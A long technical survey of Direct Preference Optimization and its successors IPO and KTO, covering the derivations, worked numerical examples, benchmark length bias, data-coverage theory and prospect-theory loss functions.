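# The rapid spread of DPO variants: IPO, KTO, ORPO, SimPO and the objectives that followed

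## Learning from preferences up to DPO in May 2023

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is a method for training a language model on human judgments about which of two responses is better. In May 2023, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that a single supervised loss could replace the reinforcement learning that such training had mostly relied on. Over the next year and a half, other researchers published dozens of alternative losses, including IPO, KTO, ORPO and SimPO. Most of them keep the outline of DPO and change one or two of its parts. In their survey of the field, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), Raheja and Pochhi write that practitioners now face an "embarrassment of riches". Understanding what the newer losses changed requires knowing the older training procedure and the algebra that turned it into DPO.

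### Preference pairs and the reward model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response y to a prompt x. It does this one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, so the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Papers on preference training call the model being trained the "policy" and write it as π_θ, where θ stands for its adjustable parameters.

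Training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect good example responses and train the model to reproduce them by minimizing

L_SFT = −E[ log π_θ(y | x) ]

where E denotes the average over the dataset. Good examples are expensive to write, and people often find it easier to compare two responses than to compose a better one. Hence the second kind of data, the preference pair: a prompt x with a chosen response y_w and a rejected response y_l (the subscripts stand for "win" and "lose").

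To learn from such pairs one needs some assumption about how quality produces choices. Nearly all of this work takes the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Each response has a hidden score r(x, y), and the probability that a person prefers one response to another depends on the difference of the scores:

p(y_1 ≻ y_2 | x) = σ( r(x, y_1) − r(x, y_2) ), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is the sigmoid, or logistic function. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 3 gives about 95%. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change the probability, and DPO depends on this. The model is a simplification. Raheja and Pochhi point out that real preferences can run in circles (A over B, B over C, C over A) and that annotators differ, and a single score per response can't represent either.

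A reward model is a network r_φ that estimates the hidden score. Developers typically take a copy of the SFT model, add a layer that outputs one number, and fit it to the pairs by maximum likelihood:

L_R = −E[ log σ( r_φ(x, y_w) − r_φ(x, y_l) ) ]

The loss is small when the network scores chosen responses well above rejected ones.

### The RLHF objective

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the reward model as a trainer. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) already had the main ingredients: a reward model fitted to human choices, and a penalty that keeps the policy from drifting too far from the model it started as. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, applied the recipe to GPT-3. The objective is

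maximize over π_θ: E[ r_φ(x, y) ] − β KL( π_θ(y | x) ‖ π_ref(y | x) )

Here the policy itself generates the responses y, and the reference model π_ref is a frozen copy of the SFT model. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from π_ref, as the average of log(π_θ/π_ref) over the policy's responses. A larger β keeps the two closer together. Without the KL penalty, the policy can move toward text that the reward model's human-labeled training data doesn't cover, and get high scores for poor responses. The penalty also preserves some variety in the output.

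Ordinary gradient descent can't optimize this expression, because generating text means picking discrete tokens, and gradients can't pass through that step. The standard remedy was PPO (proximal policy optimization), a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples responses, scores them and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The PPO setup described in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) uses the policy, the reference model, the reward model and a value model that predicts rewards partway through a response. Many small groups could not run four large networks and a sampling loop. Like DPO, two ranking losses from spring 2023, RRHF and SLiC-HF, did without reinforcement learning, but only DPO's loss was derived from the RLHF objective.

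### Deriving the DPO loss

The derivation has four steps. Take any reward function r and ask which policy maximizes the RLHF objective. Dividing by −β turns the problem into minimizing the average of log(π/π_ref) − r/β, and these terms regroup into the KL divergence between π and a particular distribution, minus a quantity that π cannot affect. A KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero exactly when the two distributions coincide, so the best policy is that distribution:

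π_r(y | x) = (1/Z(x)) · π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y)/β )

The optimal policy is the reference model reweighted by reward. With β = 0.1, if one response's reward is 0.1 higher than another's, the ratio of its probability to the other's is e (about 2.7) times what it is under the reference model. The partition function Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) over every possible response y, and it makes the probabilities add up to one. This formula for the optimal policy predates DPO, but it was of little direct use because no one can sum over all possible texts.

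The second step reads the formula backwards. If every reward function has an optimal policy, then one can recover the reward from the policy. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log( π_r(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

The third step puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry model, which uses only the difference of two rewards for the same prompt. The awkward term β log Z(x) is identical for both responses and cancels. What remains contains no reward model and nothing intractable:

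p(y_w ≻ y_l | x) = σ( β log( π_r(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x) ) − β log( π_r(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x) ) )

For the last step, put the trainable policy π_θ in the place of π_r and fit it to the preference pairs by maximum likelihood, just as one would fit a reward model. This is the DPO loss:

L_DPO = −E[ log σ( β log( π_θ(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x) ) − β log( π_θ(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x) ) ) ]

The quantity β log(π_θ/π_ref) serves as a score, which Rafailov and colleagues call the implicit reward. They also prove that the substitution loses no generality. Two reward functions that differ only by an amount that depends only on the prompt produce the same preferences and the same optimal policy. If the reference model gives every response nonzero probability, each set of reward functions equivalent in this way contains exactly one of the form β log(π/π_ref).

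DPO learns from data collected beforehand and does not sample from the policy during training, which makes it an offline objective as Winata, Zhao and colleagues (2024) use the term in *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*. Working offline reduces the compute DPO needs, but it also somewhat weakens the link to RLHF. The KL penalty no longer appears in the formula. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes it as implicit in the use of the reference model, but Raheja and Pochhi add that the constraint holds only at the optimum and does not restrain the policy on the way there. PPO applies the penalty to responses sampled from the current policy, whereas DPO evaluates the policy only on the responses in the dataset.

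### One pair, worked through

One invented preference pair will illustrate this loss and the later ones. The chosen response has 40 tokens, with log π_θ = −48 and log π_ref = −50. The rejected response has 20 tokens, with log π_θ = −23 and log π_ref = −22. The example uses β = 0.1, the default in the DPO paper.

Training has raised the log-probability of the chosen response by 2 and lowered that of the rejected one by 1. The implicit rewards are now 0.2 and −0.1, so the margin between them is 0.3 and the loss is −log σ(0.3) = 0.554. Before training, when the policy and the reference model were identical, the margin was 0 and the loss was 0.693. The policy still gives the rejected response a far higher total probability (a log-probability of −23 against −48). This does not affect the loss, because DPO measures change relative to the reference model, and the token counts do not enter the formula.

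The gradient of the loss increases the log-probability of the chosen response and decreases that of the rejected one, with a weight that depends on how wrong the implicit rewards are. The weight is close to β when the implicit rewards rank the pair in the wrong order by a wide margin, and close to zero when they rank it correctly by a wide margin, at which point the pair has almost no further influence. In the example, the weight is β times σ(−0.3), or about 0.43β. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without this weight could make the model degenerate.

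However, the loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. If the policy had instead lowered the log-probability of the chosen response to −51 and that of the rejected one to −26, the log-ratios would be −1 and −4. The margin would still be 0.3 and the loss 0.554, even though the chosen response would be less likely than it was at the start.

The paper's appendix gives the DPO loss as a short PyTorch function with six assignments and a return statement. Anyone with a dataset of preference pairs and a program for supervised fine-tuning could add the function, and could edit it just as easily.

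### What the DPO paper tested

Rafailov and colleagues ran three experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters. In the most controlled one, GPT-2-large completed the openings of film reviews, and a sentiment classifier provided the true reward. The training data had six preference pairs for each of 25,000 openings. Across 22 training runs of the various methods, DPO reached the highest reward at every level of KL divergence, beating even a version of PPO with direct access to the classifier. Both methods optimize the same objective, so this is decent evidence that DPO optimizes it well, at least on a small problem.

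The other two experiments had no true reward, so GPT-4 compared outputs in place of human raters. On summaries of Reddit posts, DPO beat the human-written reference about 61% of the time and PPO did so 57% of the time, each at its best setting. On news articles, which were not in either model's preference training data, DPO again did better, with 36% against 26%. The single-turn dialogue experiment trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on Anthropic's dataset of 170,000 helpful and harmless conversations. DPO was the only computationally efficient method to improve on the chosen responses in the test data, and it roughly matched a compute-heavy baseline that generates 128 responses and keeps the one a reward model scores highest. The comparison with PPO is weakest here because the publicly available PPO model tested never outperformed the untuned base model, so the 128-response baseline served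 as a rough proxy for PPO.

Rafailov et al. concluded that DPO, with almost no tuning, performs as well as or better than PPO-based RLHF and "meaningfully reduces the barrier" to training on human preferences. They left open whether this would hold for much larger models.

A side experiment in "Direct Preference Optimization" foreshadows a problem with much of the later literature. People preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. GPT-4 chose DPO's 54% of the time when the instructions asked for a precise and concise summary, but only 47% of the time, putting PPO ahead, when simpler instructions left out conciseness. Under the simpler instructions, GPT-4 favored longer and more repetitive summaries.

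### How the chat benchmarks score a model

Most published results for DPO variants rest on three benchmarks in which a strong model judges the answers of a weaker one. The oldest is MT-Bench, which Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. It has 80 two-turn questions in eight categories such as writing, math and coding. GPT-4 grades each of the 160 answers out of 10, and the score is the average. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of votes, while the experts agreed with each other on 81%. Agreement dropped to about 70% when the two models were close in quality, as models trained from the same starting model with different losses normally are.

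AlpacaEval 2 consists of 805 instructions. The tested model and a fixed baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, both answer each one, and GPT-4 Turbo also estimates the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, so the baseline scores 50%. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed that answer length easily distorts the win rate. Telling the baseline model to be concise lowered its win rate to 22.9%, and telling it to be detailed raised it to 64.3%.

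Their remedy is the length-controlled win rate. They fit a logistic regression that predicts the judge's verdict from the model's identity, the difference in length between the two answers and the difficulty of the instruction. Then they set the length term to zero and compute the win rate from the other two terms. This estimates what the judge would have preferred if both answers had been equally long. After the correction, the baseline model's win rate varied only between 41.9% and 51.6% under the same instructions, and the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The corrected win rate is still somewhat sensitive to length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) raised the length-controlled win rate of a model trained to obey length limits from 23% to 29% by changing only the requested length. Many of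 the improvements that papers on new losses would report were no larger than these six points.

Arena-Hard uses 500 harder prompts, many of them technical, which Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) filtered from 200,000 real Chatbot Arena prompts in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*. A judge such as GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with one from an older GPT-4 version on a five-point scale. It makes each comparison twice, with the order swapped, because judges tend to favor the first answer. A Bradley-Terry fit then turns the 1,000 verdicts into a win rate against the older GPT-4.

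The benchmarks differ in how well they separate models. Among 20 leading models, Li and colleagues found that confidence intervals did not overlap for 87.4% of model pairs on Arena-Hard, 83.2% on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 and 22.6% on MT-Bench. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, warned that small gaps between training methods on MT-Bench may be noise. They also suspected that Arena-Hard, which had no length penalty at the time, might favor long answers. A difference of a tenth of a point on MT-Bench is therefore almost no evidence that one model is better, and a win on Arena-Hard is stronger evidence if the winner's answers are no longer than the loser's.

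### The parts that later work would change

Seen as a piece of machinery, the DPO loss has five components that someone could remove or replace without touching the rest.

| Component | What DPO does | In the example pair |
|---|---|---|
| Paired data | Compares two responses to the same prompt | Both responses enter one loss term |
| Logistic link | Turns the margin into a loss with −log σ | 0.3 becomes 0.554 |
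| Reference model | Evaluates each response a second time with a frozen model | −50 and −22 |
| Summed log-probability | Adds up all tokens, whatever the length | −48 over 40 tokens, −23 over 20 |
| Separate SFT stage | Starts from a model that has already gone through SFT | Policy and reference both start at −50 and −22 |

Each of these parts of DPO has a drawback. Pairs require two answers to the same prompt and a person to compare them. The reference model takes time and memory. When Meng and colleagues trained without one, a run took roughly 20% less time and 10% less memory than a standard DPO implementation, though they note that DPO could also save that memory by computing the reference probabilities separately. Summed log-probabilities fall as responses get longer, so length can affect the comparison. The SFT stage adds a training run. Where no suitable SFT model existed, Rafailov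 and colleagues first had to make one by fine-tuning on the chosen responses. The logistic link drew the first sustained criticism, in October 2023, when researchers at DeepMind argued that it lets DPO overfit if labelers always prefer the same response in a pair.

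## October 2023: DeepMind's general objective and IPO

Five months after the DPO paper, seven researchers at Google DeepMind published *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2023), a mathematical analysis of DPO and RLHF. They formulated a single objective that has both methods as special cases, argued that both can overfit, and derived a new loss, Identity Preference Optimization (IPO). The paper went online on 18 October 2023 and appeared at AISTATS in 2024. IPO keeps DPO's preference pairs, reference model and summed log-probabilities, but replaces its logistic loss with a squared error.

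### Two approximations in RLHF

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues describe RLHF as relying on two approximations. The first, which comes from the Bradley-Terry model, is that a separate score for each response can replace preferences between pairs. The second is that a reward model trained on a fixed set of responses will also give sensible scores to the new responses the policy generates during training.

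DPO has no separate reward model, so it avoids the approximation about new responses. It still relies on the approximation about scores, and therefore on the Bradley-Terry formula. That formula rules out circular preferences. It also requires a response that always wins to have an infinitely higher reward than its rival, because a sigmoid never reaches 1. Most of the paper's case against DPO comes from this second problem.

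### The ΨPO objective

The analysis starts from preference probabilities instead of rewards. Write p*(y ≻ y' | x) for the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers y to y'. Write μ for the behavior policy, the distribution that produced the responses in the dataset, which may or may not be the reference model. The ΨPO objective (Ψ is the Greek letter psi) is

maximize over π: E[ Ψ( p*(y ≻ y' | x) ) ] − τ KL( π ‖ π_ref )

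The policy π generates y, and μ generates y', the response it is compared with. Ψ can be any non-decreasing function of a probability, and τ corresponds to β in DPO. A second general form, GPO, followed in 2024.

The algebra that gave DPO its optimal policy works here as well. Leaving out the prompt x, the solution is

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp( E_{y'∼μ}[ Ψ( p*(y ≻ y') ) ] / τ )

This is the reference model reweighted by a kind of reward, namely the average of Ψ over the opponents that y might meet.

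Now let Ψ(q) = log(q/(1−q)), the log-odds, which is the inverse of the sigmoid. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, then p*(y ≻ y') = σ(r(y) − r(y')), and applying Ψ leaves r(y) − r(y'). Averaging over opponents gives r(y) minus a number that does not depend on y. A constant shift in the reward doesn't affect the optimal policy, so this version of ΨPO has the same solution as RLHF, and therefore as DPO. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also prove in an appendix that RLHF and DPO share an optimum when the Bradley-Terry model is false, as long as the reward-fitting problem has a finite solution, which it doesn't for certain preferences.

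### How a certain preference cancels the KL penalty

Log-odds stretch the probability scale near 0% and 100%, and at 100% they are infinite. Raising the chance of winning from 50% to 73% adds 1 to the log-odds, and so does raising it from 99% to 99.6%. An objective that averages log-odds counts these two improvements equally, which is odd if the aim is to please people more often.

If everyone prefers y to y', the Bradley-Terry model requires r(y) − r(y') to be infinite, and the formula for the optimal policy gives y' a probability of zero. The KL penalty was supposed to prevent such extremes, but τ enters the formula only as a divisor. Dividing infinity by a large τ still gives infinity, so the optimal policy is the same however strong the penalty is.

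True unanimity is rare, but small samples can make a preference look unanimous. Suppose 80% of people prefer y to y'. The chance that y wins every comparison is 80% with one comparison and still about half with three (0.8³ = 0.51). *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* notes that preference datasets commonly record two responses per prompt. With a single label per pair, the observed preference is always 0 or 1, which can suggest that the winner would win every time.

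RLHF has the same defect in theory. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that it matters less in practice because the reward model is underfitted. Developers regularize reward models, and a regularized network returns finite scores even for pairs in which one response always won. If the scores differ by 3, the winner's odds rise by a factor of e³ (about 20) at τ = 1, but only by a factor of 1.35 at τ = 10, so the KL penalty works again. DPO has no separate reward model and loses this protection. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues concede that early stopping could still limit the damage, but they wanted a loss whose minimum was already a reasonable policy.

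### Deriving IPO

The remedy is to choose a bounded Ψ. The simplest candidate is the identity, Ψ(q) = q, which gives IPO its name. The objective becomes the probability that the policy's response beats a response from μ, minus the KL penalty. Since a probability never exceeds 1, no preference can overwhelm the penalty.

One could optimize this objective with reinforcement learning, using as the reward p*(y ≻ μ), the average chance that y beats a response from μ. To avoid that expense, the derivation looks for a loss on preference pairs. It begins by comparing the optimal probabilities of two responses, so that the normalizing constant cancels. Define the log-ratio gap

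h_π(y, y') = log( π(y)/π_ref(y) ) − log( π(y')/π_ref(y') )

This is DPO's margin before multiplication by β. The optimal policy satisfies one equation for each pair of responses:

h_π(y, y') = ( p*(y ≻ μ) − p*(y' ≻ μ) ) / τ

Finding a policy that satisfies all the equations is a root-finding problem. The next step turns it into a minimization by squaring the error in each equation and averaging over pairs from μ:

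L(π) = E_{y,y'∼μ}[ ( h_π(y, y') − ( p*(y ≻ μ) − p*(y' ≻ μ) )/τ )² ]

The optimal policy brings this loss to zero. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that the loss has no other local or global minimum if the policy, the reference model and μ all give positive probability to exactly the same responses.

The win rates p*(y ≻ μ) are unknown. A dataset contains only labels: I(y, y') = 1 if the labeler preferred y, and 0 otherwise. IPO puts the label where the difference of win rates stood. For any one pair this looks like a mistake, because the label averages out to p*(y ≻ y'), which is a different quantity. Over the whole distribution the mistake disappears. The gap h_π is one term that depends on y minus the same term for y', and both responses come from μ. When one expands the two squared losses, the parts that involve both the policy and the preferences reduce to the same expression,

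E_{y∼μ}[ ( 2p*(y ≻ μ) − 1 ) · log( π(y)/π_ref(y) ) ]

so the two losses differ only by a constant.

The last step uses the symmetry of a comparison. Each preference pair gives two data points: (y_w, y_l) with label 1, for which the target is 1/τ, and (y_l, y_w) with label 0, for which the target is 0. Swapping the responses only flips the sign of h, and squaring removes the sign. Writing h for h_π(y_w, y_l), the average of the two terms is

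½ [ (h − 1/τ)² + h² ] = ( h − 1/(2τ) )² + constant

The target for the chosen response over the rejected one is therefore halfway between 1/τ and 0, and the IPO loss is

L_IPO = E[ ( log( π_θ(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x) ) − log( π_θ(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x) ) − 1/(2τ) )² ]

The conference version multiplies this by τ, which does not move the minimum. Training with IPO needs the same four log-probabilities as DPO, so a programmer can turn the DPO function into IPO by rewriting the line that computes the loss.

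### Small cases worked out

Suppose there are only two responses, y_1 always beats y_2, and both π_ref and μ are uniform. Half the time y_1 is compared with itself, which counts as a tie worth ½, and half the time it is compared with y_2 and wins. Its average win rate is 3/4, and y_2's is 1/4. The difference is ½, so under IPO the optimal odds of y_1 over y_2 are exp(1/(2τ)).

| τ | Probability of y_1 under IPO | Under DPO |
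|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.51 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.993 | 1 |

As τ grows, IPO's policy returns to the uniform reference model. DPO's stays at 1.

In the same setting, a single unrepresentative label distorts DPO more than IPO. If 80% of people prefer y_1 and τ = 1, the optimal policy chooses y_1 with probability 0.57 under IPO and 0.80 under DPO. If the data contain only one comparison, which y_1 won, these probabilities rise to 0.62 and 1, which are too high by 0.05 and 0.20.

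In the invented pair from the first section, the log-ratios were 2 and −1, so the gap h is 3. With τ = 0.1, the target gap 1/(2τ) is 5, and the IPO loss is (3 − 5)² = 4. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) gives the derivative of the loss with respect to the gap as 2(h − 1/(2τ)). Here it is −4, so a training step widens the gap. At h = 5 the derivative is zero. If the gap overshoots to 7, the loss is 4 again and the next step narrows the gap. By contrast, DPO's loss at β = 0.1 keeps falling as the gap grows, from 0.554 at 3 to 0.474 at 5 and 0.403 at 7, and it approaches zero only as the gap goes to infinity.

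### The bandit experiments

The paper's experiments are bandit problems with no language model or prompt, in which a policy chooses among a few actions. In the first two, the policy consists of three adjustable numbers that a softmax converts into probabilities for actions a, b and c. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trained it for 18,000 steps with the Adam optimizer, a learning rate of 0.01 and batches of nine comparisons, and repeated each run with 10 random seeds.

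The first dataset compared each pair of three actions once: a beat b, b beat c, and a beat c. Under DPO, the probability of a went to 1 at every value of τ tested. Under IPO, the policy stayed near the uniform reference model when τ was large. At τ = 1, for instance, minimizing the IPO loss on this dataset gives a, b and c probabilities of about 0.45, 0.32 and 0.23.

The second experiment concerns an action, c, that never wins. They report that DPO sends c's probability to zero regardless of τ, whereas IPO lowers it gradually, by an amount that depends on τ. They consider this case much more common in real data, because with many possible responses and few comparisons, some responses will never win. However, the printed dataset doesn't match the description. It contains only one comparison in which a beats b and one in which b beats a, and training on these with either DPO or IPO wouldn't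 change c's standing. The runs probably included a comparison that c lost.

A third experiment, new in the conference version, uses four actions with partly circular preferences. Action 4 beats each of the others 75% of the time. Action 1 beats action 2 99% of the time but beats actions 3 and 4 only 25% of the time each. At τ = 0.1, IPO's policy favored action 4 and DPO's favored action 1, which the paper attributes to action 1's 99% win rate over action 2. That explanation is hard to accept. If all pairs appear equally often, minimizing DPO's loss ranks actions by their average win rate, which is 0.69 for action 4 and 0.50 for action 1. Action 4 also has higher average log-odds, 0.82 to 0.60. Some other feature of the experiment, such as uneven sampling of the pairs, must have produced the difference.

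Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues overstate their results when they call these minimal experiments "sufficient to prove" that IPO is better suited than DPO to learning from sampled preferences. The first experiment confirms that the minima of the two losses match the algebra, but it doesn't show how close a language model comes to DPO's minimum in an ordinary training run. The team left tests on language models to future work, and IPO's scores on those models come from later comparisons.

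### What the loss leaves free

Like DPO, IPO controls only the gap between two log-ratios. Jiang, Huang and Wei (2024) made this objection to both methods in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*, first posted in December 2023. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses by the same number changes neither loss. The policy in the first section that made both responses of the invented pair less likely would also have an IPO loss of 4. The loss keeps the ratio π(y_w)/π(y_l) close to its value under the reference model, but not the individual probabilities. Jiang and colleagues say that datasets almost never contain enough comparisons to fix those probabilities, and that the KL penalty therefore fails in IPO too. Their method, MPO, adds a separate term that trains the policy on supervised fine-tuning data.

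The DeepMind paper's proof that the IPO loss has a unique minimizer assumes that the data cover every response the policy could give. An appendix gives a counterexample for when they don't. Suppose the reference model is uniform over three responses, but μ, the policy that generates the data, produces only the first two. Then every policy with the right ratio between the probabilities of those two minimizes the loss, no matter how much probability it puts on the third.

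Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, developed this into a general result about data coverage. Their strongest condition, global coverage, requires that no policy can give any response more than C times its probability under the reference model, for some constant C. They prove that neither DPO nor IPO can guarantee a good policy without it. In their counterexample for IPO, the reference model gives two responses a probability of ½ each and a third response zero. If the first response is always preferred to the second and τ = 1, the policy (0.62, 0.38, 0) minimizes the IPO loss, but so does (0.062, 0.038, 0.9). The second policy usually produces a response that the reference model would never give, so its KL divergence from the reference model is infinite.

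RLHF needs less data coverage because its KL penalty applies to sampled responses, so a policy that moved to the third response would be penalized immediately. Song and colleagues show that if the reward model's scores lie between −R and R, the KL divergence of the RLHF optimum from the reference model can't exceed 2R/β. The data then only have to cover policies within that distance of the reference model.

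A language model gives every text a nonzero probability, so the infinite divergence can't occur. But the chosen response in the invented pair has a log-probability of −50 under the reference model, so a policy that always gave this response would exceed the reference probability by a factor of e⁵⁰, roughly 5 × 10²¹. A guarantee that scales with a constant that large is useless in practice. Real networks do better than the worst case because changing the probability of one response also changes the probabilities of similar ones, but the IPO loss doesn't ensure that they change in the right direction.

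Song and colleagues measured this problem only for DPO. They trained models of 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, once with plain DPO and once with an added KL penalty on sampled responses. The penalty cut the KL divergence from 44.9 to 27.1 in the smaller model and from 69.0 to 49.0 in the larger one. Win rates, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 42.2% to 46.4% and from 44.4% to 50.5%, respectively. So at least for DPO, a stronger KL penalty than the one implicit in the loss was useful.

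### The choice of opponents

Another objection, raised in *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025), is that IPO aims for the same gap, 1/(2τ), in every pair, whether the chosen response is slightly better or far better. In theory, averaging over many comparisons corrects for this, since a good response wins many of them and a mediocre one wins some and loses some. With two responses per prompt, there is only one comparison, so averaging happens only to the extent that the network carries over what it learns from one prompt to another.

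Even with unlimited data, IPO's optimum depends on how often μ samples each opponent. Suppose people prefer A to B 55% of the time, A to C 55% of the time, and B to C 95% of the time. A beats both rivals, but if μ samples all three equally, A's average win rate is 0.53 and B's is 0.63, so IPO gives B more probability than A (assuming a uniform reference model). If C makes up only 10% of the samples and A and B share the rest equally, A's average is higher, at 0.528 to B's 0.523. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) prove in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* that no fixed sampling distribution avoids this problem for all preferences. IPO does preserve the correct order when preferences are "strongly transitive", meaning that if A ranks above B and B above C, the preference for A over C is at least as strong as either of the other two. Every Bradley-Terry model has this property.

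So IPO does not need the Bradley-Terry assumption, but the order of its probabilities is reliable only under conditions like those that Bradley-Terry guarantees, and DPO's is no more reliable. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, measure the failure of Bradley-Terry by summing the log-odds around a triangle of responses. Differences between scores always sum to zero around a triangle, but in the example the log-odds for A over B, B over C and C over A sum to 0.20 + 2.94 − 0.20 = 2.94. No implicit reward can therefore reproduce these preferences exactly, and a larger network does not remove that part of the error.

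The results of DPO and IPO also depend on how often each pair of responses occurs in the data. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) reports a test with three responses whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 0. When 50 of the 60 comparisons were between the first and the third, both methods produced policies that ranked the best response last, and the average reward fell below its starting value, so changing the link function did not protect against the imbalance. With 10 comparisons of each pair, both methods raised the average reward.

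Chen and colleagues also studied repeated training, in which each new policy helps generate the next round of data. If the updates are aggressive and most of the data come from the latest policy, IPO can oscillate when preferences are circular, or collapse onto a few responses when preferences are strongly transitive. DPO behaves similarly. IPO's bounded target applies to one round at a time, so the shifts can accumulate when each round also updates the reference model.

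### When the overfitting argument matters

The argument against DPO concerns the exact minimum of DPO's loss, and later theory has confirmed the claim about that minimum. Wills and colleagues state as a lemma that the logistic loss is smallest when the predicted margin equals the log-odds of the true preference, which are infinite if the preference is certain. They exclude this case from their main results by assuming that every preference probability lies strictly between 0 and 1.

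In practice, though, training stops long before DPO reaches its minimum, so β still affects the result even though it has no effect at the minimum itself. DPO's gradient becomes small once the margin reaches about 3, where the weight on a pair is under 5% of its maximum. Reaching that margin takes a log-ratio gap of 30 at β = 0.1, but only 0.6 at β = 5. A higher β therefore makes the gradient shrink at a much smaller gap, although the gap would still grow without limit if training never ended. The bandit policy had only three parameters and trained for 18,000 steps, so it had far more opportunity to approach that limit than a language model that passes over its data once.

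*Learning from Saturated Data* (2026) reports a case in which β mattered a great deal. A model judged its own answers to produce the preference pairs, so many of the labels were close to arbitrary. With DPO at β = 0.1, the model solved 5.06% of test problems at the first attempt. In a sweep up to β = 5, the best configuration used the highest value and solved 13.56%, though supervised fine-tuning still did better. DPO had trouble with noisy labels, as the DeepMind argument predicts, but increasing the KL strength helped, which is not what the analysis of the exact minimum would suggest.

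More passes over the data bring the model closer to the minimum. When Song and colleagues trained for five epochs instead of one, DPO drifted further from the reference model than the version with a sampled KL penalty. Stopping early also has a drawback, according to *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024). In a simplified model that ignores word order, when the chosen and rejected responses are nearly alike, DPO steadily lowers an upper bound on the chosen response's probability and moves probability to sequences made only of the words that most distinguish the two responses. Stopping early enough to prevent this may leave the model undertrained on pairs whose responses differ more clearly.

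## December 2023 to February 2024: KTO and training without pairs

IPO changed DPO's link function, but it still needs two responses to every prompt and a judgment of which is better. Most feedback on a deployed model doesn't take this form. A user clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down under a single answer and, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes, there is no matching answer to pair it with. In *Better, Cheaper, Faster LLM Alignment with KTO*, an announcement for the company Contextual AI, Ethayarajh wrote that a company has to pay a professional to decide which of two answers better judges the state of the Italian economy, but it already has records of which customer conversations ended in a sale. These labels are cheap but noisy, since a sale also depends on the price and the customer.

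Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a loss that learns from single responses marked desirable or undesirable, dates from December 2023. The file history of Contextual AI's *archangel_kto_llama7b* (2023), one of 56 models released with the KTO announcement, begins on 6 December. The model card of Contextual AI's *archangel_kto_pythia6-9b* cites a 2023 technical report, "Human-Centered Loss Functions (HALOs)". The full paper, *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024), followed in February 2024 and presented the loss as an application of prospect theory.

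### Prospect theory and human-aware losses

Prospect theory is Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people value uncertain outcomes, such as gambles for money. Its value function has the form

v(z) = (z − z_ref)^α for gains, and −λ (z_ref − z)^α for losses

Three features of the theory matter for KTO: people judge an outcome z against a reference point z_ref, their sensitivity diminishes with distance from that point (α is below 1), and they are loss-averse (λ is above 1). In experiments from 1992, the median person had α = 0.88 and λ = 2.25. With these numbers, a $100 gain has a value of 57.5, a $200 gain has a value of 105.9, and a $100 loss has a value of −129.5. The theory also has a weighting function, which describes how people misjudge probabilities. Ethayarajh and colleagues leave it out on the grounds that people never see the full distribution of a model's responses.

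They use the value function to define a class of human-aware loss functions, or HALOs. A loss belongs to the class if one can write it as

f(x, y) = t( v( r_θ(x, y) − E[ r_θ(x', y') ] ) )

Here r_θ is a reward computed from the policy, and its average over some distribution of prompts and responses serves as the reference point. The value function v must never decrease and must be concave for gains. The function t flips the sign, so a higher value means a lower loss.

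DPO qualifies, with the implicit reward of the rejected response as the reference point and log σ as v. PPO's clipped objective and the part of the SLiC loss that enforces a margin between two responses also qualify. The full SLiC loss doesn't, because it adds an ordinary language-modeling term. Neither does conditional SFT, which trains on both good and bad responses and marks each with a control token. IPO wouldn't qualify if it were analyzed the way the paper analyzes DPO, because its loss rises again once the gap passes the target.

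A loss needs little basis in psychology to belong to the class. It doesn't have to include loss aversion, and one may choose the reference distribution to suit the loss. The proof for PPO, for example, uses a distribution that mixes the policy and the reference model in exactly the proportions that make the reference point zero.

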